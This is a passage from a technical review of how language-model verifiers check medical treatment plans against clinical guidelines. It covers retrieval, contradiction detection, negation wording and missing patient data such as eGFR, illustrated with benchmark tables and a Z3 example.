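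Sahoo and colleagues attribute the failure largely to embeddings, which they say lose the difference between a statement and its negation. Keyword search with a filter did score more than 30 times as high, but the other rows don't support blaming embeddings. Keyword search without the filter also did badly, and with the filter, embedding search did slightly better than keyword search. The filter seems to have made most of the difference. It keeps only sentences that contain one of 23 negative patterns, such as "no evidence of". (The filtered methods also searched deeper for contradictions, through 1,000 results instead of 500, which may have helped.)

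The scoring formula was probably also at fault. One claim said that the protein ALDH1 is associated with better outcomes in breast cancer, while an abstract reported that it is associated with a poor prognosis. When the classifier was given the abstract first and the claim second, it put the probability of a contradiction at 99%. In the reverse order, it put the probability of entailment at 100%. The formula averaged the results from the two orders and then subtracted points for the apparent agreement, so the contradiction scored only 0.27. Using only the first order would have given about 1.0.

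A verifier for treatment plans would need a different filter, one that matches phrases like "contraindicated", "avoid" and "do not use". It would still miss prohibitions that are worded positively, such as "reserve for patients with an eGFR above 30".

The good results also came from a small collection. In the competition itself, the systems searched about 30 million abstracts. Sahoo and colleagues' system retrieved 14% of the contradicting evidence according to an automatic judge, and 6.7% according to human assessors. The best of the eight systems the assessors checked retrieved 10%. Guideline collections are much smaller, so a verifier should do better, but the drop is a reason to test a search on the full collection a hospital will use.

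### Choosing whole guidelines

A model can also pick guidelines from a list of titles, as a doctor might, instead of searching for passages. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues tested this at Google in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (November 2026). They used BMJ Best Practice, a reference work with a long article, or monograph, on each condition, and had language models generate 3,200 patient cases from the monographs. Seven of Google's Gemini models then wrote a plan for each case. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also graded whether each plan, including its own, followed the guidance, so its own scores may be somewhat inflated. In a check of 200 plans, its grades matched physicians' grades 89% of the time.

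Gemini 3.8 Flash could choose up to five of 354 titles. Its choices included the monograph the case was based on more often for some types of request than for others.

| Type of case | Right monograph chosen |
|---|---|
| Treatment | 97.3% |
| Tests to order | 88.8% |
| Complications | 88.0% |
| Symptoms without a known cause | 56.1% |

Breathlessness could match dozens of monographs, so the last figure isn't surprising. A verifier's search is easier because a finished plan usually states a diagnosis. But if the diagnosis is wrong, the search will fetch guidance on the wrong disease, and the plan may follow that guidance perfectly. The test also counted only the one monograph behind each case, while the woman with diabetes and kidney disease may need two.

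With no guidance, 83.1% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's plans followed the recommendations. This rose to 87.0% when the model could choose one monograph, but allowing more than three brought little further gain. With a higher limit, the model retrieved the right monograph more often, but it also retrieved more irrelevant ones. Precision, the share of retrieved material that was the right monograph, fell from 58.3% with a limit of one to 19.2% with a limit of nine.

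Even when models received the right text, the amount mattered. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared full monographs with excerpts, each a condensed single section. These are the shares of plans that followed the guidance for the study's weakest and strongest models.

| Guidance supplied | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 83.1% |
| Full monographs chosen by the model | 73.2% | 88.9% |
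| Excerpts chosen by the model | 78.5% | 91.3% |
| The right monograph in full | 77.5% | 92.4% |
| The right excerpt | 86.1% | 96.2% |

The weaker model did slightly better with excerpts it had chosen itself than with the full correct monograph. A full monograph covers many kinds of patients, and the models sometimes applied a rule meant for a different kind. For example, one patient had back pain and foot weakness, for which the guidance calls for an immediate MRI. Gemini 3.8 Flash ordered the MRI in most runs when it had the excerpt. With the full monograph, it usually delayed the MRI because it applied the rule for uncomplicated back pain.

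Excerpts have the opposite weakness, because the relevant rule may be in another section. In a case of Crohn's disease, the model was given the section on tests and ordered every test it should have, but it left out the antibiotics, which appear only in the section on treatment. The metformin rule could be missed in the same way. Such gaps explain some of the 3.8% of plans that still fell short with the right excerpt. In other cases, the model had the rule but misapplied it.

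These results measure how well models write plans when given the guidance. A verifier that reads the same text would probably have similar trouble with long monographs, but the study didn't test one.

In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System with Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Care Planning Generation*, Leite, Pereira and colleagues (2026) examined whether the search method affects plan safety. They studied emergencies in sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, and arranged Brazilian emergency protocols as a tree of topics. In tree retrieval, a language model reads the titles and short descriptions, picks the relevant branches and gets their full text. GPT-4.1 wrote plans for ten invented cases with tree retrieval, with two kinds of embedding search and with no retrieval. Three physicians rated each plan's safety from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced it.

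The study counts a safety rating of 3 or lower as unsafe. With ordinary embedding search, nine of the 30 ratings (30.0%) were unsafe, compared with four of 30 (13.3%) with tree retrieval. Tree retrieval is a sensible idea, but this is weak evidence for it, because the difference is only five ratings and the average safety scores of the four methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.69). Plans written without any retrieval averaged 4.07, compared with 4.10 for tree retrieval and 3.77 for embedding search. If anything, the study suggests that a poor search may be worse than none.

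### Old rules and other countries' rules

A search can also return a rule on the right subject that is out of date or comes from another country. The similarity score doesn't show this, since last year's edition of a guideline is nearly identical to this year's.

Bergamaschi and colleagues built two further sets of cases around such differences. The first has 630 cases based on recently updated US guidance. In one, a 57-year-old man has mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of heart disease or stroke over ten years. The old guidance recommended drugs only at a risk of 10% or higher, but the new guidance lowered the cutoff to 7.5%, so he should now start treatment. A verifier using the old guidance would flag a correct plan to treat him and pass one that leaves him untreated.

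The second set has 731 pairs of cases that compare US and international guidance. For a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a ten-year risk of 4.5%, the US edition recommends a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The international edition, which follows NICE here, does not. (Two current guidelines that disagree within one country are a different problem, because no search can settle which of them is right.)

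| Average over seven Gemini models | Updated guidance | US cases | International cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance supplied | 70.9% | 69.2% | 58.1% |
| With web search | 75.5% | 68.8% | 62.3% |
| Right edition supplied | 85.9% | 82.4% | 77.0% |

(Most of these figures are calculated from the averages and changes that the paper reports.)

The models tended to fall back on old or American rules, and web search only partly corrected this. Supplying the wrong edition lowered adherence below the no-guidance level for all seven models. The models were following the text they were given, which is what a verifier's designer wants, but it means that the check will apply outdated rules if its collection is outdated.

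Each passage needs a label with its publisher, country and date so that the search can exclude superseded or foreign editions before ranking the rest.

### On the right topic but no use

In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) split chatbot answers to questions on mental health and pregnancy care into claims, then retrieved ten passages for each claim from a collection of 30.3 million. A language model labelled 200 passages from each search method on five qualities, and its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample. The table compares MedCPT, an embedding model trained on medical searches, with Qwen3, a newer general one.

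| Quality of the passage | MedCPT | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| About exactly the right subject | 36.5% | 56.5% |
| About the right patients and situation | 7.5% | 27.0% |
| From a reliable source | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| Affirms or contradicts the claim | 18.5% | 42.0% |
| Cut from the document at a sensible place | 96.5% | 95.5% |
| All five | 2.0% | 14.5% |

Even with the better search, only about one passage in seven was fully usable. The passages were weakest in how well they fit the patient. A passage on metformin in adults with diabetes is on topic for the woman with an eGFR of 25, but it doesn't help decide whether she can take the drug.

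Huang and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 give each claim one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, no evidence or ambiguous. Replacing MedCPT with Qwen3 cut "no evidence" verdicts from 26.0% to 8.0% of claims. "Supported" verdicts rose from 65.0% to 78.3%, while "refuted" verdicts rose only from 5.0% to 7.1%. Many of the claims were true, so some of the added "supported" verdicts were correct. But clinicians had found errors in 86 of the 225 sentences in the test, and the better search raised the number of these sentences caught only from 17 to 22, about a quarter. Searching the web instead of the fixed collection lowered the number caught to between 13 and 15.

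The search had barely improved for safety checking, though a developer who watched only the "no evidence" rate would think it had become much better.

### When the search finds no rule

A verifier could treat "no evidence" as a reason to flag the plan. The counts below, calculated from Huang and colleagues' percentages for Qwen3 and GPT-5.4, give an idea of the downside.

| Verdicts that count as a flag | Errors caught, of 86 | Correct sentences flagged, of 139 |
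|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 22 | 17 |
| Refuted or no evidence | 36 | 41 |
| Refuted, no evidence or ambiguous | 48 | 54 |

Flagging "no evidence" caught 14 more errors and raised 24 more false alarms. That might be worthwhile in this test, where more than a third of the sentences were wrong. In a hospital where nearly all plans are acceptable, almost every extra flag would be a false alarm.

A better option is to report the result without treating it as a pass or an alarm. "The metformin rule applies below an eGFR of 30, and this patient's is 60" shows that the rule doesn't apply to this patient, whereas "No rule found on metformin and kidney disease" only describes the search. The second message should therefore list the names and dates of the documents searched and the drug-condition pairs tried. A pharmacist who sees that the search covered a diabetes guideline but not the drug label can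 then check the label.

The verifier can also detect some failed searches by looking for text that is known to exist. Modern US prescription drug labels have a contraindications section, which reads "none" if there aren't any. If the verifier can't find that section for a drug in the plan, the search has failed, and the verifier should report this and withhold a pass until someone has checked the label.

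## How reliably do language models recognise a contradiction in medical text?

A model can give the wrong verdict even when the search has found the metformin rule and the model also has the patient's eGFR of 25 and the plan. Researchers have reported accuracies from about 4% to 96% on closely related questions, and much of that range seems to come from how they worded the questions.

### Clinical trial reports, 2023 and 2024

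Two public contests tested whether models could tell if a breast cancer trial report entailed or contradicted a statement. The dataset, NLI4CT, pairs sections of 1,000 trial reports with 2,400 statements that experts had labelled. The best system in 2023 had an F1 of 0.856.

A good F1 doesn't prove that a system understood the reports, because it may have learned which phrases tend to appear in false statements. To test for this, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, turned 500 of the statements into 5,000 edited ones. Some edits kept the meaning, such as changing "14 days" to "2 weeks". Others made a true statement false, such as changing "14 days" to "3 hours". The contest had two new scores:

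faithfulness = edits that reversed the correct label and changed the verdict / all edits that reversed the correct label

consistency = edits that kept the meaning and left the verdict the same / all edits that kept the meaning

Faithfulness counts only statements that the system had judged correctly before the edit. Consistency ignores whether the verdict was right.

The 25 systems averaged 0.72 for faithfulness and 0.67 for consistency, compared with 0.5 on both for random guessing. On average, they missed about 28% of the reversals and changed their verdict after a third of the edits that should have made no difference.

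GPT-4, with no extra training, had the highest faithfulness (0.95) but a consistency of only 0.78. A verifier like this would detect most changes that matter, but would change its verdict about one time in five when a plan was reworded. A system based on BART, an older and smaller model, had a faithfulness of 0.03, meaning that it kept its verdict after 97% of the edits that reversed the meaning. Its F1 of 0.66 did not show this failure.

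Most of the reversals turned a true statement into a false one, so a system that tends to answer "contradiction" gets an inflated faithfulness score. This may explain the results of two teams that both used Gemini Pro without extra training and differed mainly in their prompts. One had an F1 of 0.75 and a faithfulness of 0.83, while the other had a lower F1 (0.69) but a higher faithfulness (0.90).

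The contests had no "neutral" label, so they couldn't show whether a model can distinguish a treatment that the text rules out from one it doesn't mention, as a plan check must.

### One patient, two questions

The 2025 benchmark that includes the metformin patient uses all three labels. Jullien and colleagues wrote ten items for each of four types of reasoning and gave them to six models, including o3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered every item ten times with a plain prompt and ten times with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

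The researchers also asked the models directly about the medical point behind each item. The averages below are calculated from the results for each model.

| Type of reasoning | Example of a mistake | Correct verdicts | Correct answers to the direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | Concluding that a cream speeds up healing because 8 of 20 wounds healed, with no comparison group | 46% | 93% |
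| Drug, dose, diagnosis and schedule together | Expecting metformin to benefit a patient with badly damaged kidneys | 5% | 96% |
| Evidence against a doctor's opinion | Accepting a doctor's diagnosis of a pulled muscle despite bacteria in the urine | 24% | 93% |
| Severity of risk | Ranking injection-site pain above heart attacks because more patients had it | 9% | 86% |

(Jullien and colleagues report an average of 0.04 for the second type and 0.25 overall, although their detailed results give about 0.05 and 0.21. They put the average for the direct questions at 0.918.)

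The second type is closest to checking a treatment plan. In the metformin item, the model was given the woman's details and her dose, then had to judge the statement that this treatment should control her blood sugar, lower her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The expected verdict was "contradiction". One response gave that verdict and explained that the drug was contraindicated. Another gave "neutral" on the grounds that metformin isn't known to protect the kidneys, without mentioning the danger.

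For the direct question, the models had to say whether it was true that this dose was contraindicated because an eGFR below 30 greatly raises the risk of lactic acidosis. A reversed version described the dose as acceptable. The models answered these questions almost perfectly.

Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the medical facts but can't combine them when they reason. That may be partly right, but the two questions also differ in other ways. The direct question states the rule, while the model has to recall it to give the three-way verdict. The prompt for the direct question also includes an instruction to use "established medical knowledge", whereas the three-way prompt covers only how a statement relates to a text. A model could reasonably treat the three-way prompt as an instruction to ignore everything outside the text. Random guesses would be right half the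 time on the direct question and a third of the time on the three-way verdict.

Random guessing would be right about a third of the time, so a score of 5% means that the models consistently chose a different label from the researchers. Their answers were also stable, with an average of 87% of a model's answers to an item agreeing. This pattern could mean that the models interpreted the labels differently from the researchers, although a shared mistake in reasoning would also produce it.

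### Are the labels right?

Some of the expected verdicts are disputable. Even if metformin is too dangerous for the woman, nothing in her record makes it impossible for the drug to control her blood sugar, so "neutral" is defensible under the researchers' own definition.

Strictly speaking, the item fits none of the three labels. Jullien and colleagues consider situations where the protocol is followed, and in those situations nobody with an eGFR of 25 takes metformin. The record therefore already conflicts with the rule before the model reads the statement about benefits.

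The cause-and-effect items have a similar problem. The template labels an unproven claim that a drug works as a "contradiction", but a trial without a comparison group can't show whether the drug works or not. Jullien and colleagues themselves say the correct answer to the wound cream item is "neutral".

These disputes matter less for a hospital than for a theory of how models reason. If a verifier treats "neutral" as a pass, it will let the metformin plan through whether or not the model's answer was justified.

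A bigger weakness is that "contradiction" is the expected answer to every drug-and-dose item. A program that always gave that answer would score 100%, but it would also flag every acceptable plan. The items include no acceptable regimens, so they measure misses but not false alarms. There are also only ten items, all built from one template, and asking each one ten times doesn't make up for that. Jullien and colleagues call their conclusions "indicative rather than definitive".

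The 96% for direct questions should be read with similar caution. Anyone who knows that metformin is dangerous when the kidneys are failing can answer both versions of the metformin question without looking at the patient's eGFR. A better test would keep the rule and change the patient, so that the answer is "true" at an eGFR of 25 and "false" at 60.

Even so, the gap is a reason to ask a verifier directly whether the plan breaks the retrieved rule, rather than whether it is likely to help. The experiment changed too many things at once to show which part of the wording matters most. A follow-up experiment could test this by keeping the three labels and adding only the rule, then only the permission to use medical knowledge.

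### Telling the model how to reason

The same group then tried giving models a written procedure for each type of reasoning. Their system, CARENLI, prompts a language model to play four roles in turn (Jullien, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*).

1. The planner decides which of the four types of reasoning an item needs.
2. The solver follows the procedure for that type. For drug-and-dose items, it lists the drug, dose, schedule and patient details, checks whether they are compatible and then gives a verdict.
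3. The verifier checks the solver's facts and whether it followed the procedure.
4. The refiner makes the smallest edits that fix any problem the verifier found.

The researchers doubled the benchmark to 80 items and tested four models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest average gain, from 34.4% with a plain prompt to 76.7% with CARENLI. Scores on the drug-and-dose items also rose, but those items remained the hardest.

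| Accuracy on drug-and-dose items | Plain prompt | CARENLI | CARENLI, told the type of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.5% | 48% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 33.8% | 48% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 14% | 25% |

For the last column, Jullien and colleagues skipped the planner and gave the solver the correct type. They attribute most of the remaining errors to planners that chose the wrong type, and the jump for DeepSeek R1 supports this. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a counterexample, because fewer than half of its verdicts on the drug-and-dose items were right even though its planner recognised 92% of them.

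The last column is the most relevant because a plan verifier always answers the same type of question and needs no planner. DeepSeek R1's 90% is encouraging, but it comes from 18 of only 20 items, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

The solver's instructions also explain that, for these items, the answer is "contradiction" whenever the regimen breaks a medical constraint, so some of the gain must come from telling the models how the researchers use the label. Even instructions for the wrong type of item helped. On items that set evidence against a doctor's opinion, models given the wrong procedure were right 68% to 75% of the time, compared with 21% to 32% with ordinary prompts. This fits the idea that the models had partly misunderstood the task. But because "contradiction" is the expected answer to every drug-and-dose item, the higher scores could also come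 from models becoming more likely to give that answer.

In one example, following a procedure helped DeepSeek R1 catch an overdose. An elderly patient with leukaemia was to receive 120 mg of fludarabine per square metre of body surface a day for 14 days. The standard course is 25 mg per square metre a day for five days, so the total dose was more than 13 times too high. Using the procedure, the model compared the doses and rejected the claim that the treatment would prolong the patient's life. When it reasoned freely, it noted that doctors use fludarabine for this leukaemia and accepted the claim. The "contradiction" label is much easier to defend here than in the metformin item.

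CARENLI's own verifier is harder to assess. The abstract describes its reliability as "near-ceiling", but its accuracy on drug-and-dose items was between 16% and 49%, almost the same as the solver's. A verifier that approved every answer would score exactly as well as the solver. The same numbers appear in another table as the solver's accuracy before refinement, so there may be a reporting error. On items about severity of risk, when the researchers supplied the type, three models' accuracy halved exactly after refinement, from 100% to 50%, 70% to 35% and 60% to 30%. A counting mistake seems more likely than a real effect.

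### Does reasoning step by step help?

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, made little difference in the 2025 benchmark, although it often helps with mathematics. The average score rose from 0.196 to 0.226.

Prompting a model to reason step by step usually makes it slightly worse at understanding ordinary clinical text. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, compared prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning on 95 models and 87 tasks based on patient records, case reports and online consultations. Step-by-step prompting lowered the average score of 82 models (86.3%). Strong models lost little, with Gemini 2.5 Flash falling from 44.8 to 43.3 and GPT-4o from 44.2 to 40.7, while weaker models tended to lose more.

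The losses were larger when the written reasoning was longer and smaller when it stayed close to the medical terms in the record. Incorrect answers also tended to have reasoning with more numbers, units and abbreviations, all of which are common in treatment plans.

Wu and colleagues' averages combine eight kinds of task, only one of which is natural language inference, so the effect on contradiction verdicts could be different. Many newer models also reason before answering by default, so the choice of prompt matters less.

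A verifier has to explain its verdict, because a pharmacist can't do much with the word "contradiction" alone. But the explanation may be wrong. On three difficult tasks, a judge model found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's explanations and in about a quarter of those from two large open models. In some cases, a model treated a patient's past illness as current. In a plan check, that error could trigger a warning about a contraindication that no longer applies.

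### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models on the 2025 benchmark or CARENLI. The closest newer evidence comes from tests in which a model reads a source text and judges whether it supports a claim.

In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined five such tests into a set of 14,274 claims, each paired with a research article. The possible verdicts were "support", "contradict" and "not enough information". GPT-5, GPT-4o and several other large models were between 71.7% and 73.6% accurate on average. The researchers also trained two small models (3 billion parameters each) for this task that did about as well as GPT-5.

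Faulty labels, rather than similar ability, may explain why such different models score almost the same. Two annotators reviewed 200 errors made by the small models. In 139 of them, the model's answer was also acceptable or the claim was too poor to judge. If the same were true of GPT-5's errors, its real error rate would be closer to 8% than 27%. That is only a rough guess, because the annotators didn't review GPT-5's errors or look for cases where a model agreed with a wrong label.

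People find these verdicts hard too. Three annotators with biomedical training judged 100 claims separately and then agreed on joint answers. Their separate answers matched the joint ones on 73, 75 and 78 claims.

Jin and colleagues also used one of their small models to check about 57,000 statements in published guidelines against the articles they cite. It flagged around 2,700 as contradicted. The annotators reviewed 100 of these and confirmed 32. Here too, real errors were rare and most of the flags reviewed were wrong. Some of the unconfirmed flags arose because the model saw only the article's abstract.

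Contraindications don't seem especially hard for language models to read once a passage states them. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) gave small open models a passage and asked them to pick from a list the disease that a drug treats or the disease that rules it out. When the passage contained the answer, the models used contraindications as well as they used indications. This is encouraging for a verifier with working retrieval, although checking a plan is harder than picking a disease from a list.

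Models differ widely on tests of pure logic. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, a 2026 benchmark of open models, five models trained to follow instructions never detected a contradiction in a chain of statements. They seemed to treat the task as completing the chain. Two larger models of the same kind almost always failed. Models trained to reason did better, but none reached 95%.

The strongest commercial models are probably much better at recognising contradictions, but the medical evidence is limited and mixed. GPT-5 found only 18.6% of the conflicts between guideline rules in Xie and Du's test, and the judges in Ji and colleagues' MedRAGChecker study often disagreed about the same passages. Neither study included the leading models of late 2026.

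### "Avoid", "not recommended" and "use with caution"

Three verdicts are too few to cover the different ways guidelines word their recommendations. The table shows how different wordings would affect a plan to start metformin, assuming each applies to the patient.

| Guideline wording | Verdict on "she starts metformin" | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "Contraindicated" | Contradiction | Very little |
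| "Avoid" | Usually contradiction | The advice may allow exceptions |
| "Not recommended" | Contradiction or neutral | It can mean "we advise against this" or "we make no recommendation" |
| "Use with caution" | Neutral | The drug is allowed, but the plan may need closer monitoring |
| "Not contraindicated" | Neutral | The drug is allowed, but nobody is recommending it |

Suppose the woman's eGFR were 38, in the range where the FDA does not recommend starting metformin. If the verifier answers "contradiction", the clinician sees the same result as for a patient with an eGFR of 25, for whom the drug is contraindicated. If it answers "neutral", the clinician sees the same result as if the FDA had given no advice.

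One remedy is to ask separate questions. In *Directional AI Advice*, a 2026 experiment on medical advice from AI, a model recorded whether each piece of advice recommended a treatment and whether it cautioned against it. Both answers could be "yes", because clinical guidance often does both. A plan verifier could ask separately whether the guideline forbids the action, advises caution and sets conditions. Fixed rules could then block the plan, attach a warning or pass it.

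Rayeed and colleagues made a similar distinction when they had a language model sort sentences about drugs and diseases. One category covered drugs that patients with a disease must not use, and another covered drugs that may cause or worsen the disease or need caution. The study then counted both as contraindications. That was enough to measure how often texts mention a drug's risks, but a verifier that merged the two categories would treat advice to use a drug cautiously as a ban on using it.

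Models seem to be most reliable when a guideline strongly recommends a treatment or describes it as harmful or useless. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) used recommendations from the American Heart Association, and a model gave its highest scores to these two groups. The model was less certain about weaker recommendations, where the evidence is also less clear.

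Newer models still disagree about how strongly guideline text supports a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, several models judged whether quotations from guidelines fully supported clinical claims. Among the 527 claims that GPT-5.4 wrote, GPT-5 mini found a mismatch in strength between claim and quotation in five, and Grok 4.3 found a mismatch in 15. GPT-5 mini rated 76% of the claims as fully supported and 100% as at least partially supported, compared with 64% and 97% for Grok 4.3. The models mostly agreed on whether a quotation supported a claim at all but disagreed on how fully, which can determine whether a verifier issues a warning or blocks a treatment plan.

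### "Not", "unless" and leading questions

Negation causes errors even in short phrases. In *CXR-ContraBench* (2026), small medical models that read chest X-rays sometimes chose an answer such as "No X" when the condition was present, and rewording the answer didn't eliminate these errors. One of the models, MedGemma 4B, did worst with "No evidence of X", a very common phrase in medical records.

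Double negatives are harder. Suppose a guideline reads "do not withhold metformin unless the eGFR is below 30". For a patient with an eGFR of 60, the guideline calls for metformin. A model that reacts to "do not" and "metformin" could flag a plan that includes the drug and accept one that omits it.

For a patient at 25, the literal sentence only removes the instruction to keep giving metformin, so a plan that includes the drug gets a neutral verdict. Most clinicians would read the sentence as a warning against metformin, so a verifier that correctly applies the literal meaning can still pass a dangerous plan. There seems to be no published test of how well current models handle double negatives in medical text.

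"Not" can also have more than one meaning. Suppose a rule allows a drug if the patient is not pregnant, and the patient's record never mentions pregnancy. Under one reading, anything unproven counts as false, so the patient can have the drug. Under another, the question stays undecided. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could follow a specified reading in artificial logic puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every puzzle correctly when the prompt specified the reading. Three open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading, and their answers often changed when the rules were reordered.

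Bao and colleagues left out double negatives, and their puzzles have no medical content. But their result suggests an easy precaution, which is for developers to state in the prompt what "not" means when the record doesn't mention something. Without that instruction, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with each other on all 120 puzzles. They evidently share a default reading of "not", which may differ from the one a hospital wants.

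The wording of the verifier's question can also bias the answer. For example, "Is it not correct that this plan is safe?" encourages the model to agree. To avoid this, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses matched pairs of questions that begin "Is it true that" and "Is it false that". A verifier could ask in both forms whether the plan breaks the rule, and send the plan to a clinician if the answers conflict. This would catch verdicts that depend on the wording, but not a model that misreads the rule the same way both times.

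## What happens when patient facts are missing, numerical or misread?

No language model, solver or clinician's fixed rule can reliably apply the metformin rule if the woman's eGFR is missing or misread. This is why the fixed rules in MedDEx did much worse with a free-text summary than with structured patient facts.

### No eGFR on record

Suppose the woman's record lists chronic kidney disease but no eGFR. A plain contradiction test passes the plan, but a pharmacist would also want to know whether the plan would break the rule at some possible eGFR.

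A stricter test searches for such a value. In the earlier Z3 program, this means deleting the line that gives her eGFR and replacing the rule with its negation.

```
s = Solver()
s.add(Not(Implies(eGFR < 30, Not(metformin))))  # rule is broken
s.add(metformin)                                # plan
print(s.check())                                # prints: sat
```

Here "sat" means that some possible eGFR, such as 20, would make the plan violate the rule. The plain test passes a plan if it obeys the rule for at least one possible eGFR, while the stricter test passes it only if it obeys the rule for every possible eGFR. Running both tests distinguishes a plan that breaks the rule from one whose compliance depends on a missing fact.

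| Kidney information on record | Can the plan obey the rule? | Can the plan break the rule? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGFR of 60 | Yes | No | Pass |
| eGFR of 25 | No | Yes | Flag |
| "Chronic kidney disease" | Yes | Yes | Ask for the eGFR |
| "Stage 3 chronic kidney disease" | Yes | No | Pass |

The last row shows that a range can be enough to check a rule. Stage 3 means an eGFR between 30 and 59, and no value in that range breaks this rule, although the FDA's advice against starting metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45 might still apply.

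Many programs instead treat anything absent from the record as false. This is reasonable for some facts. If a well-kept allergy list doesn't mention penicillin, the patient probably isn't allergic to it. But it is a poor assumption for measurements, because a patient with no recorded eGFR could have healthy or failing kidneys.

Treating absent facts as false also makes the result depend on the rule's wording. "No metformin if the eGFR is below 30" and "metformin only if the eGFR is 30 or above" forbid the same plans when the eGFR is known. But if it is missing, the program treats both "below 30" and "30 or above" as false, so the first rule passes a metformin plan and the second blocks it.

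A verifier that applied the stricter test to every condition would flag nearly every plan, because a drug can have a dozen contraindications and few records contain enough information to exclude them all. Clinicians would soon ignore the verifier. Developers therefore have to decide what a missing entry means for each fact. They could treat an item as false if it is missing from a list that staff keep complete, and require a recent value for the few measurements, such as eGFR, that decide whether a drug is dangerous. A prompt for a recent eGFR would be more useful to a clinician than a general warning.

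### Four values instead of two

VerClin, Fan and colleagues' system for matching patients to guidelines, assigns each guideline condition one of four labels. The condition "eGFR below 30" is *entailed* if the patient's eGFR is 25 and *contradicted* if it is 60. The condition is *both* if the evidence conflicts, such as when two notes give different values for the same test, and *unknown* if there is no evidence.

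Guidelines often join conditions with "and" or "or", so VerClin needs rules for combining the values.

| First condition | Second condition | First and second | First or second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | Contradicted | Contradicted | Entailed |
| Entailed | Unknown | Unknown | Entailed |
| Contradicted | Unknown | Contradicted | Unknown |
| Entailed | Both | Both | Entailed |
| Contradicted | Both | Contradicted | Both |
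| Unknown | Both | Both | Both |

A single contradicted condition settles an "and", and a single entailed condition settles an "or". A missing fact therefore matters only if it could change the answer. If a rule covers patients with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR below 30, it can't apply to someone without diabetes, so nobody has to look for that person's eGFR. ("Not" swaps entailed and contradicted, and leaves the other two values as they are.)

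Each guideline in VerClin has triggers, which make it relevant to a patient, and may have exclusions, which rule it out. An entailed exclusion overrides any trigger. If the evidence about an exclusion conflicts, VerClin marks the guideline as unresolved. But if an exclusion is unknown, a guideline with an entailed trigger still counts as a match.

A guideline might recommend metformin for type 2 diabetes unless the eGFR is below 30. If a patient with diabetes has no recorded eGFR, VerClin would keep the recommendation, much as the plain contradiction test would pass the plan. A language model rechecks unknown conditions that could change the outcome, but it can use only the evidence in the case, so it can't supply the missing eGFR.

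Fan and colleagues tested VerClin on two sets of health questions from OpenAI's HealthBench, which grades answers against checklists. The scores are out of 100.

| System | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning | 40.35 | 46.92 |
| GPT-5.2 with five retrieved guidelines | 45.71 | 69.89 |
| VerClin | 50.44 | 74.38 |

These scores probably overstate how well VerClin would do elsewhere. Its guidelines came from HealthBench's grading checklists, though not the ones for the test questions, and the researchers corrected its rules after studying its failures on the benchmarks. They call the results "fitted benchmark performance". Without those corrections, VerClin scored 69.45 on HealthBench Professional, slightly below ordinary retrieval.

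VerClin also guides how an answer is written but doesn't check the finished answer, so the scores don't measure how well four-valued logic would catch an unsafe plan.

### Filling gaps by inference

Sometimes a record implies a fact without stating it. In *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification*, a language model infers such facts before Z3 checks whether a patient can join a trial. In one example, the trial accepts only people who score 3 or more on the ECOG scale, where 0 means fully active and higher scores mean more limited by illness. A 63-year-old man walks independently and does his own shopping, but his record has no ECOG score, so Z3 alone could assign him a 3 and accept him. The language model infers that his score must be low, and Z3 then finds the contradiction.

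The researchers tested the system on 600 patient-trial pairs, and in half of them the patient was eligible. The table gives averages over three language models for the 2023 cases, which had the most fragmented patient information. Accepting an ineligible patient is equivalent to passing an unsafe plan.

| Method | Eligible patients accepted | Ineligible patients rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 91.3% | 24.7% |
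| Language model and Z3 | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Language model, Z3 and inferred facts | 75.7% | 75.7% |

Z3 made most of the difference. Across all three years of cases, adding inferred facts raised accuracy only from 72.4% to 72.8%.

Inference helped more in a test designed around missing evidence. The researchers took cases that the system had judged correctly both with and without inference, then had a language model rewrite the records so that they only hinted at some of the facts. On the rewritten records, the system was right 98.0% of the time with inference and 91.5% without it. It wrongly accepted ineligible patients twice with inference and 15 times without it.

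If the text gives no hint about a missing fact, the system leaves it open, and Z3 can again assign it a value that satisfies the rules. In one case, the record lacked details that the trial required about the patient's hernia and fitness for surgery, and the system accepted an ineligible patient. The text will often give no hint about a missing eGFR, because people can lose much of their kidney function without feeling ill.

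A verifier for treatment plans would be safer if it let inferred facts raise a flag but never clear one. If a patient has dialysis three times a week, the verifier can reasonably infer that her kidneys have failed and flag metformin. If her record contains only a note that she feels well, it shouldn't infer that her eGFR is above 30 and clear the flag.

### Recognising that a question can't be answered

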